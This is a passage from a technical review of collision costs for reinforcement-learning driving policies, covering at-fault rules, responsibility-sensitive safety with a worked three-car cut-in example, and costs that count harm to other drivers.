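Cornelisse and colleagues published both overall and at-fault collision rates for the same policies, which shows how many collisions a fault rule leaves out. Their rule is a simplified version of NAVSIM's. A collision is at fault if the other vehicle is in front of the ego vehicle at impact and the ego vehicle's velocity points towards it. The rule has no lane-change test, so the distracted driver's collision with the ego vehicle would not count.

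All the policies learned by self-play, and most also had a penalty for straying from recorded human driving. The table gives the percentage of test runs with any collision, then the percentage with an at-fault collision. The interactive scenes are the 200 in which the recorded paths cross most often.

| Human driving used in training | 10,000 random scenes, recorded traffic | 200 interactive scenes, recorded traffic | 200 interactive scenes, rule-based traffic |
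|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 / 2.1 | 8.7 / 4.9 | 7.6 / 3.8 |
| 10 minutes | 3.9 / 1.4 | 6.9 / 3.0 | 7.4 / 3.1 |
| 30 minutes | 2.0 / 0.7 | 6.0 / 2.6 | 5.6 / 2.8 |
| 3 hours | 1.6 / 0.6 | 5.2 / 2.8 | 6.5 / 3.6 |
| 30 hours | 1.4 / 0.8 | 4.2 / 2.1 | 5.2 / 2.2 |

On the random scenes, the rule excludes about a fifth of collisions for the policy trained without human data, and nearly two-thirds for the policies trained with ten minutes to three hours of it. Speed may explain the difference, since the policy without human data finishes a scene in 3.8 s on average, against 6.4 s for the others. A car that gets ahead of the recording tends to hit things in front of it, while a slower car is more likely to be hit from behind by recorded cars, and the rule excludes only the rear collisions.

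The size of the reported improvement depends on whether the rate counts all collisions or only at-fault ones. Three hours of human data cut at-fault collisions by a factor of 3.5 but all collisions by a factor of 1.7. The choice of rate can also change how policies rank. SMART, a model trained to imitate 52 days of recorded driving, had more collisions than the policy trained by self-play alone (4.4% against 2.7%) but fewer at-fault ones (1.6% against 2.1%).

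On the interactive scenes, the rule excuses 44% to 57% of collisions in recorded traffic and 45% to 58% in rule-based traffic. If it mainly removed collisions with recorded cars that could not brake, it should excuse far fewer in rule-based traffic, where cars brake for a vehicle ahead. Rule-based cars follow fixed paths and cannot steer away, so some of these collisions may still be unavoidable. Others may result from the ego vehicle's own actions, such as crossing in front of another car. The published figures do not separate the two kinds, and the argument for excusing collisions under log replay does not apply to those the ego vehicle caused.

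Counting only at-fault collisions does not remove every distortion that replay introduces. In BehaviorBench, a self-play policy had its highest at-fault collision rate when it drove among recorded cars. A policy that expects other cars to make room will hit recorded cars from behind or while changing lanes, and both count as at-fault collisions.

The severity of the excused collisions is also unclear, because Cornelisse and colleagues measured it only for at-fault collisions. In those, the ego vehicle's speed changed by an average of 2.1 m/s for the policy without human data and 1.8 m/s for the one with it. The distracted driver's 5.5 m/s is well above both averages but would have been excluded. Cornelisse and colleagues say that what makes a fair test of collision avoidance, beyond fault rules of this kind, is a difficult and open question.

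### Loopholes in the rules

Besides counting side contacts with pedestrians and cyclists, Theodoridis and colleagues closed two other gaps in NAVSIM's rule. One was that the original rule excused the ego vehicle for backing into a moving car, because the contact was at the ego vehicle's rear. Backing into a parked car already counted as at fault, because the rule first checks whether the other road user is stopped. Under the revised rule, no contact is excused as a rear-end collision while the ego vehicle is moving backwards.

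Cornelisse and colleagues warn that a policy rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to do so in reverse. Exempting collisions with vehicles that are not in front makes sense for cars that drive forwards. But under their at-fault rule, read literally, a reversing policy would not be at fault for anything it backed into, even a parked car, because the other vehicle would never be in front of it. Their training penalises all collisions, so the policy would have no reason to exploit this, but the at-fault rate would not count these collisions.

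The other gap was that a plan got half a mark for hitting a static object such as a barrier or a traffic cone. Theodoridis and colleagues changed this to zero. A lower penalty is reasonable for knocking over a cone, but the half mark also applies to hitting a concrete barrier. The score's weights reduce the effect of this half mark. A plan that hits a barrier with full marks for progress and comfort scores 0.29 if it also fails the time-to-collision test, while a plan that safely stays still and earns nothing for progress scores 0.58.

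Theodoridis and colleagues also check for contact more often. They fill in the path between the points a model outputs and check it 100 times a second, or every 10 cm at 10 m/s. Many models output only two points per second, which are 5 m apart at that speed, so checking only those points could miss a collision with a small road user or register a front contact as a side contact. NAVSIM itself simulates the path at ten steps a second.

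The second version of NAVSIM adds a different kind of exemption, giving every plan full marks on any test that the human driver's recorded path fails. This protects planners from errors in the recording and from situations that nobody could have handled. But the exemption covers the whole test rather than the particular failure, so if a labelling error makes the human appear to hit one car, a plan that hits a different car in the same scene also gets full marks for avoiding collisions.

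Such gaps matter more when the scores are used for training. Li and colleagues simulated 8,192 plans for each training scene, recorded NAVSIM's scores for each plan, and trained a network to generate plans that match a requested set of scores. When they requested higher scores, overall performance got worse. The best-scoring plans often lie close to failing a pass-or-fail test, and the network produced aggressive plans that failed it to make more progress. They fixed most of this by replacing two of the tests with finer signals, including the projected time to collision at each moment, and adding a little noise to the progress and overall scores.

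## Responsibility-sensitive safety

Geometric fault rules depend on where two vehicles touch and how they are moving at that moment. Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) depends on what each driver did in the seconds before. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) introduced it at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They began by noting that no car can rule out every accident, because a car hemmed in on a motorway cannot stop its neighbours from steering into it. They therefore set a weaker goal: an automated car should never cause an accident, and should make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. The standard comes from tort law, where a duty of care obliges people to be reasonably careful when they could harm others. RSS turns five rules of thumb into mathematics:

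1. Do not run into the car ahead.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on your right of way if others fail to give it.
4. Take care where you cannot see far.
5. Avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another.

### Safe distances

Suppose a rear car at speed $v_r$ follows a front car at speed $v_f$ in the same lane. The safe longitudinal distance is the gap at which the rear car can still stop in time in the worst case that the rules allow. In that case, the front car suddenly brakes at $b_{\max}$. The rear car accelerates at $a$ for a response time $\rho$, and then brakes at only $b_{\min}$. The gap must be at least

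$$d_{\text{long}} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+ .$$

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers during its response time. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. The gentlest braking the rear car may respond with, $b_{\min}$, is smaller than the hardest braking the front car may use, $b_{\max}$.

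The lateral distance follows the same idea sideways. Each car accelerates towards the other at $a_{\text{lat}}$ for the response time and then brakes sideways at $b_{\text{lat}}$. A car that starts with a sideways speed $u$ towards the other (negative if it is moving away) covers

$$D(u) = u\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{lat}}\rho^2 + \frac{(u + \rho a_{\text{lat}})^2}{2b_{\text{lat}}}$$

before it stops moving over. For starting speeds $u_1$ and $u_2$, the gap between the cars' sides must be at least

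$$d_{\text{lat}} = \mu + \left[D(u_1) + D(u_2)\right]_+ .$$

The margin $\mu$ allows for the small sideways wobble of any moving car. With $\rho$ = 1 s, $a_{\text{lat}}$ = 0.2 m/s² and $b_{\text{lat}}$ = 0.4 m/s², a car moving sideways at 1 m/s towards a neighbour going straight needs a lateral gap of about 3 m plus $\mu$. Two 2 m wide cars centred in adjacent 3.5 m lanes are 1.5 m apart, so at that speed the lateral distance is unsafe almost from the start of a lane change.

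### Dangerous situations and proper responses

A situation is dangerous when the longitudinal and lateral distances between two cars are both unsafe. It is normal for only one to be unsafe, as when cars travel side by side with no longitudinal gap or queue with no lateral gap. Each driver's duty, called the "proper response", depends on which distance became unsafe second.

- If the longitudinal distance became unsafe last, the rear car may accelerate at no more than $a$ during the response time and must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the gap is safe. The front car must not brake harder than $b_{\max}$.
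- If the lateral distance became unsafe last, each car has the response time to react. After that, a car that is moving towards the other must brake sideways at $b_{\text{lat}}$ or harder until it stops moving over.

The second case includes the rule against reckless cut-ins, which has no separate formula. When a driver changes lanes too close to another car, the longitudinal distance is already unsafe and the lateral distance becomes unsafe too, so the driver must stop moving over. A lane change with enough room never creates this danger.

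If the other car fails to respond properly, the driver must also escape the danger, using a legal manoeuvre, when one is available. A manoeuvre is legal only if it respects the driver's duties to every other car.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an agent responsible for an accident if it did not comply with its proper response. Judging by contact geometry alone would sometimes assign responsibility differently. If a car stops on a hill and rolls back into the car behind it, the rear car is hit at its front, but the driver who rolled back is responsible.

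### Why nobody crashes if everybody complies

The proof covers one pair of cars at a time, starting from a moment when their situation is not dangerous. If it never becomes dangerous, they cannot collide, because the distance between them must be unsafe both longitudinally and laterally before any contact. If it does become dangerous, the distance that has just become unsafe was still sufficient for the worst case a moment earlier. The worst case assumes exactly the proper responses, so cars that follow them either return to a safe distance or stop approaching each other without touching. The argument then restarts from the next safe moment. It applies to every pair, so no two cars collide.

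Responsibility-sensitive safety requires that a car's duties to different neighbours never conflict. In a lane, each duty limits the car's acceleration, so the car can satisfy them all by staying within the lowest limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that adding a duty to speed up when another car approaches fast from behind could conflict with the duty to brake for the car ahead. They left it out so that each pair of cars could be checked separately.

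The result assumes that all cars comply, start from a safe situation, and never brake harder than $b_{\max}$. The basic version also assumes parallel lanes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend it to junctions by giving one route priority, and to hidden road users by letting drivers assume that those users also behave reasonably. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), an introduction to the mathematics, gives an example of what the assumptions exclude. If a comet hits the front car and stops it instantly, the rear car may crash, but its driver is not responsible.

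If only some drivers comply, as can happen on roads shared with human drivers, a weaker guarantee still holds. A car that keeps the safe distance and responds properly will not run into the car ahead, provided the car ahead brakes no harder than $b_{\max}$ and does not reverse.

### The cut-in with F and G

In the three-car example, the ego vehicle enters at 20 m/s, 25 m ahead of F, which is doing 30 m/s. G follows F at the same speed, 15 m behind. Take a response time of 1 s, a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s², and minimum and maximum braking of 4 and 8 m/s². F needs a gap behind the ego vehicle of

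$$30 + 1 + \frac{32^2}{8} - \frac{20^2}{16} = 134 \text{ m},$$

and G needs a gap behind F of

$$30 + 1 + \frac{32^2}{8} - \frac{30^2}{16} \approx 103 \text{ m}.$$

Both gaps are far too short. F was already closing on the ego vehicle from the next lane, so the longitudinal distance was unsafe and only the lateral distance kept the two cars out of danger. The ego vehicle removed that protection by moving over. Its proper response was to stop moving over within a second, and it broke a rule by completing the lane change.

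F had no such duty at first, since it was driving straight. Once the ego vehicle had failed to respond properly, F had to escape if it legally could. It did so by braking at 6 m/s², within the 8 m/s² limit that its duty to G imposed. G had been following much too closely all along and had a duty to fall back, so it is responsible for hitting F.

Either offender, the ego vehicle or G, could have prevented the crash alone by leaving more distance. If G had been 103 m behind F, the gap would have shrunk by only 18 m, even with the same slow reaction. If the ego vehicle had entered 134 m ahead of F, F's driver could have reacted after a second, braked at only 0.7 m/s² and still ended more than 50 m behind the ego vehicle. F would have slowed so gradually that G's driver could have started braking at 6 m/s² up to six seconds after F and still not hit it. Keeping to the distance rule therefore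 also protects the second car back, though that car is not part of the rule.

F's braking shows a limit of the fifth rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a legal evasive manoeuvre cannot cause another accident, because it respects the driver's duties to everyone else. That holds if the car behind is also complying, but G is only 15 m away, so F's legal braking causes another accident.

### When the offender is outside the crash

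F and G collide, and the ego vehicle broke its duty only to F. Read literally, the definition of responsibility could cover the ego vehicle too, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply the definition to the cars that collide. They discuss a similar case without deciding who is responsible. A yellow car follows a red car at a safe distance, and the yellow car's driver can't see a stationary blue car ahead of them both. The red car swerves around the blue car at the last moment, and the yellow car hits the blue car.

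The yellow driver could have avoided this by always allowing for a stationary car hidden ahead. At 30 m/s, with braking at 10 m/s², that would require a gap of 45 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that motorway drivers commonly keep much less, and therefore let the yellow driver assume that the red driver is keeping a proper distance from whatever is in front. On that assumption, the yellow driver is not responsible. The red driver responded improperly to the blue car but took no part in the collision, and the researchers conclude that it is unclear whether the red driver can be blamed for it.

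In both cases, a car breaks a rule and drives on untouched while two others collide. The missing blame is obvious in the yellow car's case but not in the cut-in, because G was too close. The same thing happens in every induced crash with clear sight lines. The proof shows that if two cars collide in full view of each other, at least one of them did not respond properly, so RSS can always assign responsibility within the colliding pair without considering a third car. If an at-fault collision cost used RSS as its fault rule, the ego vehicle's cost would therefore still be zero when it induces such a crash.

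### RSS as a training cost

A designer can instead penalise the breach itself, whether or not anyone crashes:

$$c_{\text{RSS}} = w\,\mathbb{I}[\text{ego vehicle breaks its proper response}],$$

charged at every time step. This changes the incentive for the cut-in, which under the weights of Cornelisse and colleagues adds 0.036 to the return by saving the wait behind a lorry. Suppose the ego vehicle is in breach for 2.5 s from the fifth second of the trip. The discounted sum over those 25 steps is about $13.4w$, so a weight above 0.0027 makes the cut-in a loss. That is less than a two-hundredth of the collision penalty of 0.75. So small a weight is enough because the breach is certain, whereas a collision with the ego vehicle is only a risk.

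Penalising every dangerous situation would be simpler, but it would also penalise cars endangered by others. The table shows which of the three vehicles would be penalised in self-play.

| Penalty for | Ego vehicle | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own collisions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Collisions for which RSS finds the car responsible | No | No | Yes |
| Breaking the proper response | Yes | No, if it goes on to open the gap | Yes |
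| Being in a dangerous situation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third penalty applies to the two drivers whose mistakes caused the crash, and establishing the cause doesn't require a second run of the simulation. Its weakness is that it depends on the breach, not the harm, so the penalty for the cut-in is the same whether G is 15 m or 150 m behind F.

Published work uses a softer version. Some of the researchers behind the 2024 review of reward functions later built RSS distances into a reward of their own, which Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) describe in *Balancing Progress and Safety*. The penalty rises smoothly as the agent gets closer to another road user than it should:

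$$P = \frac{1}{\left(1 + e_x^{P_x} + e_y^{P_y}\right)^{4}}.$$

Here $e_x$ is the gap between the two vehicles along the road, as a fraction of the desired clearance, and $e_y$ is the corresponding fraction across the road. The exponents $P_x$ and $P_y$ are 2 or 4, depending on how the vehicles meet. The reward averages two such penalties, one with fixed clearances and one with clearances from RSS. For a car straight ahead in the same lane, where $P_x$ is 4, the penalty is 0.06 at the full RSS distance, 0.78 at half of it and 1 on contact. Only the most dangerous neighbour counts at each step.

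An agent was trained in CARLA to cross junctions without traffic lights at up to 6 m/s, using a camera and a laser scanner. It was then tested on three junctions it had not seen. The table gives percentages of test runs at three traffic densities, each expressed as a share of the maximum number of vehicles and obstacles.

| Reward | Density | Collided | Left the road | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
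| Progress, rules, driving style and comfort | 0.5 | 35.5 | 0.2 | 64.0 |
| The same with the risk penalty | 0.5 | 19.6 | 7.3 | 73.1 |
| Progress, rules, driving style and comfort | 0.75 | 53.9 | 0.1 | 45.5 |
| The same with the risk penalty | 0.75 | 30.5 | 8.9 | 60.6 |
| Progress, rules, driving style and comfort | 1.0 | 62.7 | 0.0 | 36.3 |
| The same with the risk penalty | 1.0 | 38.8 | 12.8 | 48.4 |

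Both rewards also penalise collisions. The risk penalty lowered the collision rate by 21 percentage points on average, but the agent left the road more often, which offset 38% to 54% of that reduction. Abouelazm and colleagues call this a necessary trade-off between keeping a distance and finishing the task.

The result is weaker evidence for RSS than it first appears. The experiment added the whole risk penalty, including the fixed clearances, and no run isolated the RSS part. For vehicles on crossing paths, the most common conflict at a junction, the part of the penalty that varies is based on time to collision, not RSS. The published formulas cover a car ahead, an oncoming car and a static obstacle, but give no longitudinal distance for a car following the agent, so most of the penalty for cutting in ahead of F would be missing.

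### RSS as a filter on actions

A filter checks each action before the car carries it out and replaces the unsafe ones. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines a perfect filter as one that intervenes only when an action would take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can keep itself safe. When the policy chooses $a$ in state $s$, the filter outputs the action $\phi(s,a)$. Training runs as usual, except that the next state and the reward both depend on $\phi(s,a)$. With RSS as the filter, the ego vehicle could start to drift towards F's lane but would have to stop, and it would wait behind the lorry.

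Several driving systems work on this principle. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes some that switch to a rule-based emergency manoeuvre when the policy's action fails a safety check, and others that block the action and use the rejection to update the policy. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024), which presents a planner based on an extended version of RSS, cites one system that uses RSS to block actions during training and testing.

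A policy trained behind a filter has no incentive to learn caution, because the filter prevents the bad outcomes and the reward does not depend on how often it intervenes. If an engineer later shortened the filter's safe distances, the policy would probably cut in closer immediately. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) addresses this by penalising the filter's corrections. A correction comes before any violation, and its size reflects how unsafe the original action was. The penalty alone does not keep the car safe during training, so the recommended method also uses the filter.

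*Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared an RSS filter with a learned one by applying each to the same driver, a standard car-following formula called the Gipps model, for about 7,200 km of simulated driving with an unusually high share of dangerous situations.

| | RSS filter | Learned filter |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions per 1,000 km | 8.5 | 7.5 |
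| Hard braking by the filter per 1,000 km | 92.6 | 58.3 |
| Collisions per million km, converted to normal traffic | 8.0 | 4.8 |

The first row amounts to about 61 collisions against 54, a difference that could be due to chance. The drop in hard braking, from about 670 cases to 420, is too large to be chance. According to the study, the learned filter has a lower collision rate largely because it avoids cars behind. RSS requires the least of a driver toward cars behind, since the front car only has to limit how hard it brakes.

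### Making others crash within the rules

Under that limit, an ego vehicle can obey every rule and still make others crash. For example, all three cars are travelling in one lane at 30 m/s, with F a safe 103 m behind the ego vehicle and G 15 m behind F. The ego vehicle brakes to a stop at 8 m/s² for no reason. F responds after a second, brakes at 4 m/s² and stops in time. If G starts braking 1.8 s after F, it hits F at 7.2 m/s. The ego vehicle stayed within its limit and F complied with RSS, which assigns responsibility for the crash to G.

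Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, reached a related conclusion by translating part of RSS into a deontic logic, which reasons about what an agent ought to do rather than what will happen or what it can do. In their version, RSS forbids aggressive driving and permits assertive driving. They derived from it that a car may facilitate an accident in traffic, which they consider clearly undesirable and a reason to refine the rules.

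In *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2020) trained an attacking car on a simulated three-lane motorway. The attacker earned a reward when the car being tested crashed into any vehicle and was at fault under rules based on RSS. The reward was 1 if the tested car had made no attempt to avoid a rear-end or lane-change crash, and 0.5 if it had. The attacker lost points if the other vehicle was at fault. The fault rules were simplified, since they considered only the step before the crash.

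The tested car learned to drive by reinforcement learning and had an additional safety check. The table shows how many at-fault crashes it had in a million episodes at each traffic density. The last column covers its collisions with other vehicles in which the attacker was not involved.

| Cars on the road | Without attacker | With attacker | With attacker, crash into a third car |
|---|---|---|---|
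| 10 | 51 | 1,172 | 96 |
| 15 | 69 | 755 | 45 |
| 20 | 45 | 677 | 55 |

The attacker was involved in over 90% of the crashes. Crashes into third cars were about as numerous as crashes without an attacker, so many of them might have happened anyway. But in 102 of them, the tested car was changing lanes and made no attempt to abandon the lane change. No crash of this kind occurred in the three million episodes without an attacker. The attacker probably induced these crashes, but confirming this would require rerunning each episode with the attacker driving normally.

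Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the tested car's weakness to its reward, which penalised every collision equally. In one episode, the car could either hit the vehicle ahead or be hit by the one behind. It abandoned its lane change and hit the vehicle ahead. A cost that accounted for responsibility would have given it a reason to prefer being hit from behind.

In *Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward*, Liu, Mu and colleagues (2021) trained up to three attackers together. An attacker gained 10 if the tested car collided with anything and lost 10.5 for changing lanes or accelerating or braking beyond a threshold, so the penalty for a single aggressive act exceeded the reward for a crash. This limit on driving style is much cruder than RSS, but it led to the same kind of behaviour. In one case, two attackers occupied the lane beside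 the tested car while it was following another vehicle. The tested car failed to slow down and hit the vehicle ahead, while the attackers kept driving calmly.

The tested car usually crashed more often when there were more attackers. On the motorway, attacks on a policy trained with a form of Q-learning succeeded in 13.6% of episodes with one attacker and 58.2% with three. Attacks on a policy trained with PPO succeeded in 1.9% and 3.7%. Liu and colleagues do not report how often the tested car crashed without attackers, or how many crashes directly involved an attacker.

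Both experiments reward the attacker for a crash, which no designer of an ordinary driving policy would do. An ordinary policy with an ego-only cost would learn to block a lane this way only if doing so saved it time.

Other testing methods use RSS more directly. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) uses it to decide who was responsible for a crash that a search program has produced, for example between a car and a pedestrian. *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) includes the RSS distance in the search agent's reward. Such a search can find crashes among third parties only if it measures responsibility for more than the tested car and the one it hits.

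### Parameters and caution

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say openly that the parameters trade safety against usefulness. If the assumed $b_{\max}$ is too low, a front car may brake harder than the formula allows for, and the guarantee fails. If it is infinite, every car ahead counts as a stationary obstacle and normal traffic becomes impossible. They propose that regulators choose the values. The choice makes a large difference in the three-car example:

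| Response time, minimum and maximum braking | F behind the ego vehicle | G behind F |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s, 4 and 8 m/s² | 134 m | 103 m |
| 1 s, 6 and 8 m/s² | 91 m | 60 m |
| 0.3 s, 4 and 8 m/s² | 101 m | 70 m |
| 0.3 s, 8 and 10 m/s² | 48 m | 23 m |
| 1 s, 4 m/s² and infinite | 159 m | 159 m |
| Actual gap | 25 m | 15 m |

The ego vehicle and G are in breach in every row, so the verdict on this crash is the same throughout the table. Ordinary traffic is harder to judge. If every car kept 103 m at 30 m/s, a lane would carry about 1,000 cars an hour, compared with about 2,200 at the 45 m typical of the Intelligent Driver Model. The values in the third row, which Hasuo quotes as an example, still limit the lane to about 1,400. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves considered 45 m unrealistic when they excused the yellow driver.

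"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" gives two reasons why its safety rules need not make a car too cautious. First, an automated car reacts faster and brakes better than a person, so it can follow at a shorter distance. Second, the paper rejects the extreme reading of the duty of care, under which a lane change must not affect anyone else's motion, because a car that followed it would block traffic in most countries. The first reason helps an automated car that follows others but does little for one that cuts in, because the distance it must leave behind it depends on how quickly the driver behind reacts and brakes, and that driver may be human.

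*Vision Zero* (2019) claims that a version of RSS built into driver assistance would not reduce traffic flow. This version replaces the original braking profile, which suits a robot, and relies on mild interventions that most drivers would accept. The paper estimates that this could prevent about 99% of front-to-rear crashes, a projection based on the sensing abilities of existing systems. Others have tried to fit RSS's parameter values to data, and *eRSS-RAMP* cites a calibration for cut-ins with a short time to collision. It also warns that RSS+, a stricter variant, can make cars over-cautious.

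RSS also divides duties between drivers by fixed rules. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (2023) instead trains a model to estimate how much of the effort to avoid a collision each driver should take on.

### Later formal versions

Hasuo recasts each RSS rule as a pair: a condition that a car can check now, and a proper response that is safe whenever it starts with the condition satisfied. A check in the present is then enough to establish that the car can stay safe. The car must obey the five rules of thumb, and the proof relies on the assumption that others do too. Hasuo concludes that a vehicle is not responsible for an accident as long as it obeys them, which would give manufacturers a clear limit on their liability. If courts applied only the distance formulas, such a limit might excuse needless braking like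 that in the earlier example. He notes that many people working on standards advocate RSS, particularly in the effort towards IEEE 2846, a standard on the assumptions that safety models make about other road users.

Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, rewrote the rules for a straight road precisely enough for a computer to check, and found gaps in the original. The 2017 distance formula assumes that each car always knows the others' exact speeds, while Roohi and colleagues allow for delayed measurements. If F has been braking at 6 m/s² for a second and G still has the old reading, G will calculate 103 m when it needs 123 m. The response time may absorb such errors, but the original proof does not model them. The 2017 definitions also let the safe longitudinal distance shrink almost to zero, and they can leave the start of a dangerous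 situation undefined.

Roohi and colleagues posed five problems for automatic proof tools and examined nine such tools, none of which could even express them. Four of the problems concern whether traffic that follows the rules stays safe and keeps moving. The fifth concerns traffic in which some cars break the rules, as the ego vehicle and G both do in the cut-in.

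## Costs that count harm to others

A penalty for breaking RSS depends on the ego vehicle's conduct and is the same whether or not anyone gets hurt. A designer can instead include harm in the cost, whoever suffers it. The simplest way is to count every collision in the scene. Another is to add other drivers' weighted rewards to the ego vehicle's reward. A third is to penalize the ego vehicle only for the harm its action added.

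### Counting every collided vehicle

Yan, Kreidieh and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Automatic Control of Vehicular Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, trained small numbers of automated cars to improve the flow of mixed traffic. Their reward covers everyone on the road. On a closed circuit it is the average speed of all vehicles, and on an open road it is the number of vehicles that get through per hour. For simulators that allow vehicles to collide, they subtract a penalty:

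$$r_t = \text{traffic objective} - w\,n_t.$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of collided vehicles after step $t$, and $w$ is a weight large enough to discourage the automated cars from causing collisions.

This cost includes the crash between F and G. Suppose the penalty is 0.75 per collided vehicle, the collision weight used by Cornelisse and colleagues, and the cut-in comes at the fifth second of a nine-second trip. F and G then collide at about 8.5 s, and their combined discounted penalty is 0.64. The cut-in gains 0.036 by avoiding the wait behind the lorry, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of the crash is below about 5.6%. Under an ego-only cost, it is worthwhile even if the crash is certain.

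If the cut-in came one second later, F and G would collide half a second after the ego vehicle reached its goal. A simulator that ends the episode on arrival would miss the crash, so the count has to continue for a few seconds after arrival.

Yan and colleagues did not test the penalty. They ran their experiments in the traffic simulator SUMO with its safety checks on, which prevent most collisions, and compared speeds and throughput rather than crashes. On the open roads, the simulator removes any vehicles that still collide and leaves them out of the throughput, so a crash between any two cars slightly lowers the reward even without a penalty.

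### Crashes the agent had no part in

The same count includes crashes that the ego vehicle did not cause. On average, these crashes add the same cost whatever the ego vehicle does, so they do not change which policy is best, but they introduce noise that ego-only costs avoid. The underlying difficulty is the credit-assignment problem of working out which agent's earlier action led to a later reward or cost.

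In the tests by Cornelisse and colleagues, 0.44% of vehicles collided, which is about 0.07 crashes in a scene of 32 vehicles if each crash involves two. Suppose that a cut-in raises the chance of a crash behind it by one percentage point. The table shows roughly how many scenes with the cut-in, and how many without, are needed for the difference in crashes to reach twice its standard error.

| Unrelated crashes per scene | Scenes needed of each kind |
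|---|---|
| None | 400 |
| 0.07 (trained drivers) | 6,000 |
| 1 (early in training) | about 80,000 |

A critic, the network that predicts the return, can remove some of this noise. If two other cars are already about to collide when the ego vehicle acts, a critic that observes them will predict the penalty, so the penalty will not be attributed to the action. But the critic cannot predict that a driver will look away two seconds later. Yan and colleagues trained without a critic, partly because one for a system-wide objective would probably need to observe all the traffic at once. Their systems held at most 50 vehicles at a time, and they expect their method to extend to much larger systems only if the objective splits into local parts, such as the throughput of one stretch of road.

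Unrelated crashes can also distort what the policy learns. Their cost adds up for as long as the ego vehicle is in the scene, so a policy can lower its cost by leaving early. With one unrelated crash every nine seconds, each further second adds about 0.17 to the cost before discounting. If a collision ended the episode, an untrained policy that was unlikely to reach its destination could lower its total cost by driving into a barrier, which adds 0.75.

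### Social value orientation

Social value orientation comes from social psychology, where it describes how people divide rewards between themselves and others. In a driving reward it is an angle $\phi$:

$$R = r_{\text{own}}\cos\phi + r_{\text{others}}\sin\phi.$$

At 0° the agent cares only about itself, and at 90° only about others. At 45° the two parts have equal weight.

*Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021) applied this to a car that has to join a motorway from a slip road. The motorway carried 20 simulated human drivers and four automated cars, which shared their observations by radio but not their decisions. The human drivers followed the Intelligent Driver Model and changed lanes by the MOBIL rule, with a politeness setting based on data about how selfish real people are. The researchers arranged the traffic so that no automated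 car could open a gap alone.

They split the social part of the reward in two. "Cooperation" covers the other automated cars and "sympathy" covers the human drivers, and a second angle sets the balance between them. The sympathy term is a sum over the human drivers nearby,

$$\sum_k \frac{u_k}{\eta\,d_k^{\psi}},$$

where $u_k$ is a driver's utility, such as speed, $d_k$ is the distance to that driver, and $\eta$ and $\psi$ are constants. A successful merge earns a separate bonus, about ten times as important in practice as the other terms.

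When the automated cars were selfish, or cooperated only with each other, a human driver on the slip road failed to merge in most of the 2,000 test episodes. When all four automated cars also had sympathy for human drivers, the merge failed in 12.2% of episodes, and 12.8% of episodes contained a crash. With only one such car, the merge failed in 74.4% of episodes, and 74.5% contained a crash.

The two percentages are almost the same because a car on the slip road cannot stop in the simulator, so if nobody makes room it hits the barrier at the end. An ego-only cost misses this harm too, since the car that did not make room touches nothing. These crashes give little evidence about crashes like the one between F and G. In separate tests of what the network should observe, the best version failed to merge in 1.7% of episodes but had a crash in 8.3%. If every failed merge is a crash, the merge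 succeeded in about four in five of the episodes with a crash. The study does not report which cars were in those crashes.

*Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021), from the same group, compared angles of 0° (selfish) and 45° using a different training method and treated every human driver as selfish. Over 3,000 test episodes, the 45° cars had far fewer collisions than the 0° cars. With the 45° cars, the merging car typically got about 450 m along the road, compared with about 220 m when it crashed among selfish cars.

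The automated cars learned several ways to help. One slowed down and held back the traffic behind it while the merging car pulled in. Another moved to the left lane to leave a gap, and a third did the same and then changed lanes again to get back up to speed. Slowing down in front of a line of cars made G run into F, but it caused no trouble here, presumably because cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model brake without delay. The researchers acknowledge that they used no real drivers or realistic driving data.

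### Why neither extreme works best

Toghi and colleagues trained many sets of cars with angles from 0° to 90° to find the angle that minimised an equal mix of crashes and failed merges. An intermediate angle did better than either extreme. Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, also hold that neither extreme is optimal, and use an intermediate angle that they tuned in advance.

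The formula suggests why. At 0°, a car gets no reward for making room for others. At 90°, the reward for its own driving has no weight, so if that reward includes its collisions, hitting a lamp-post carries no penalty.

The same trade-off appears in the three-car example if each car's utility includes a penalty of 0.75 for its own collision. The table shows the highest chance of a crash between F and G at which the cut-in is still worthwhile.

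| Angle | Highest acceptable chance of the crash |
|---|---|
| 0° | No limit |
| 15° | 21% |
| 30° | 9.8% |
| 45° | 5.6% |
| 60° | 3.3% |
| 75° | 1.5% |

At 45° the ego vehicle's gain and the other drivers' losses have equal weight, so the limit is the same as when the cost counts every collided vehicle.

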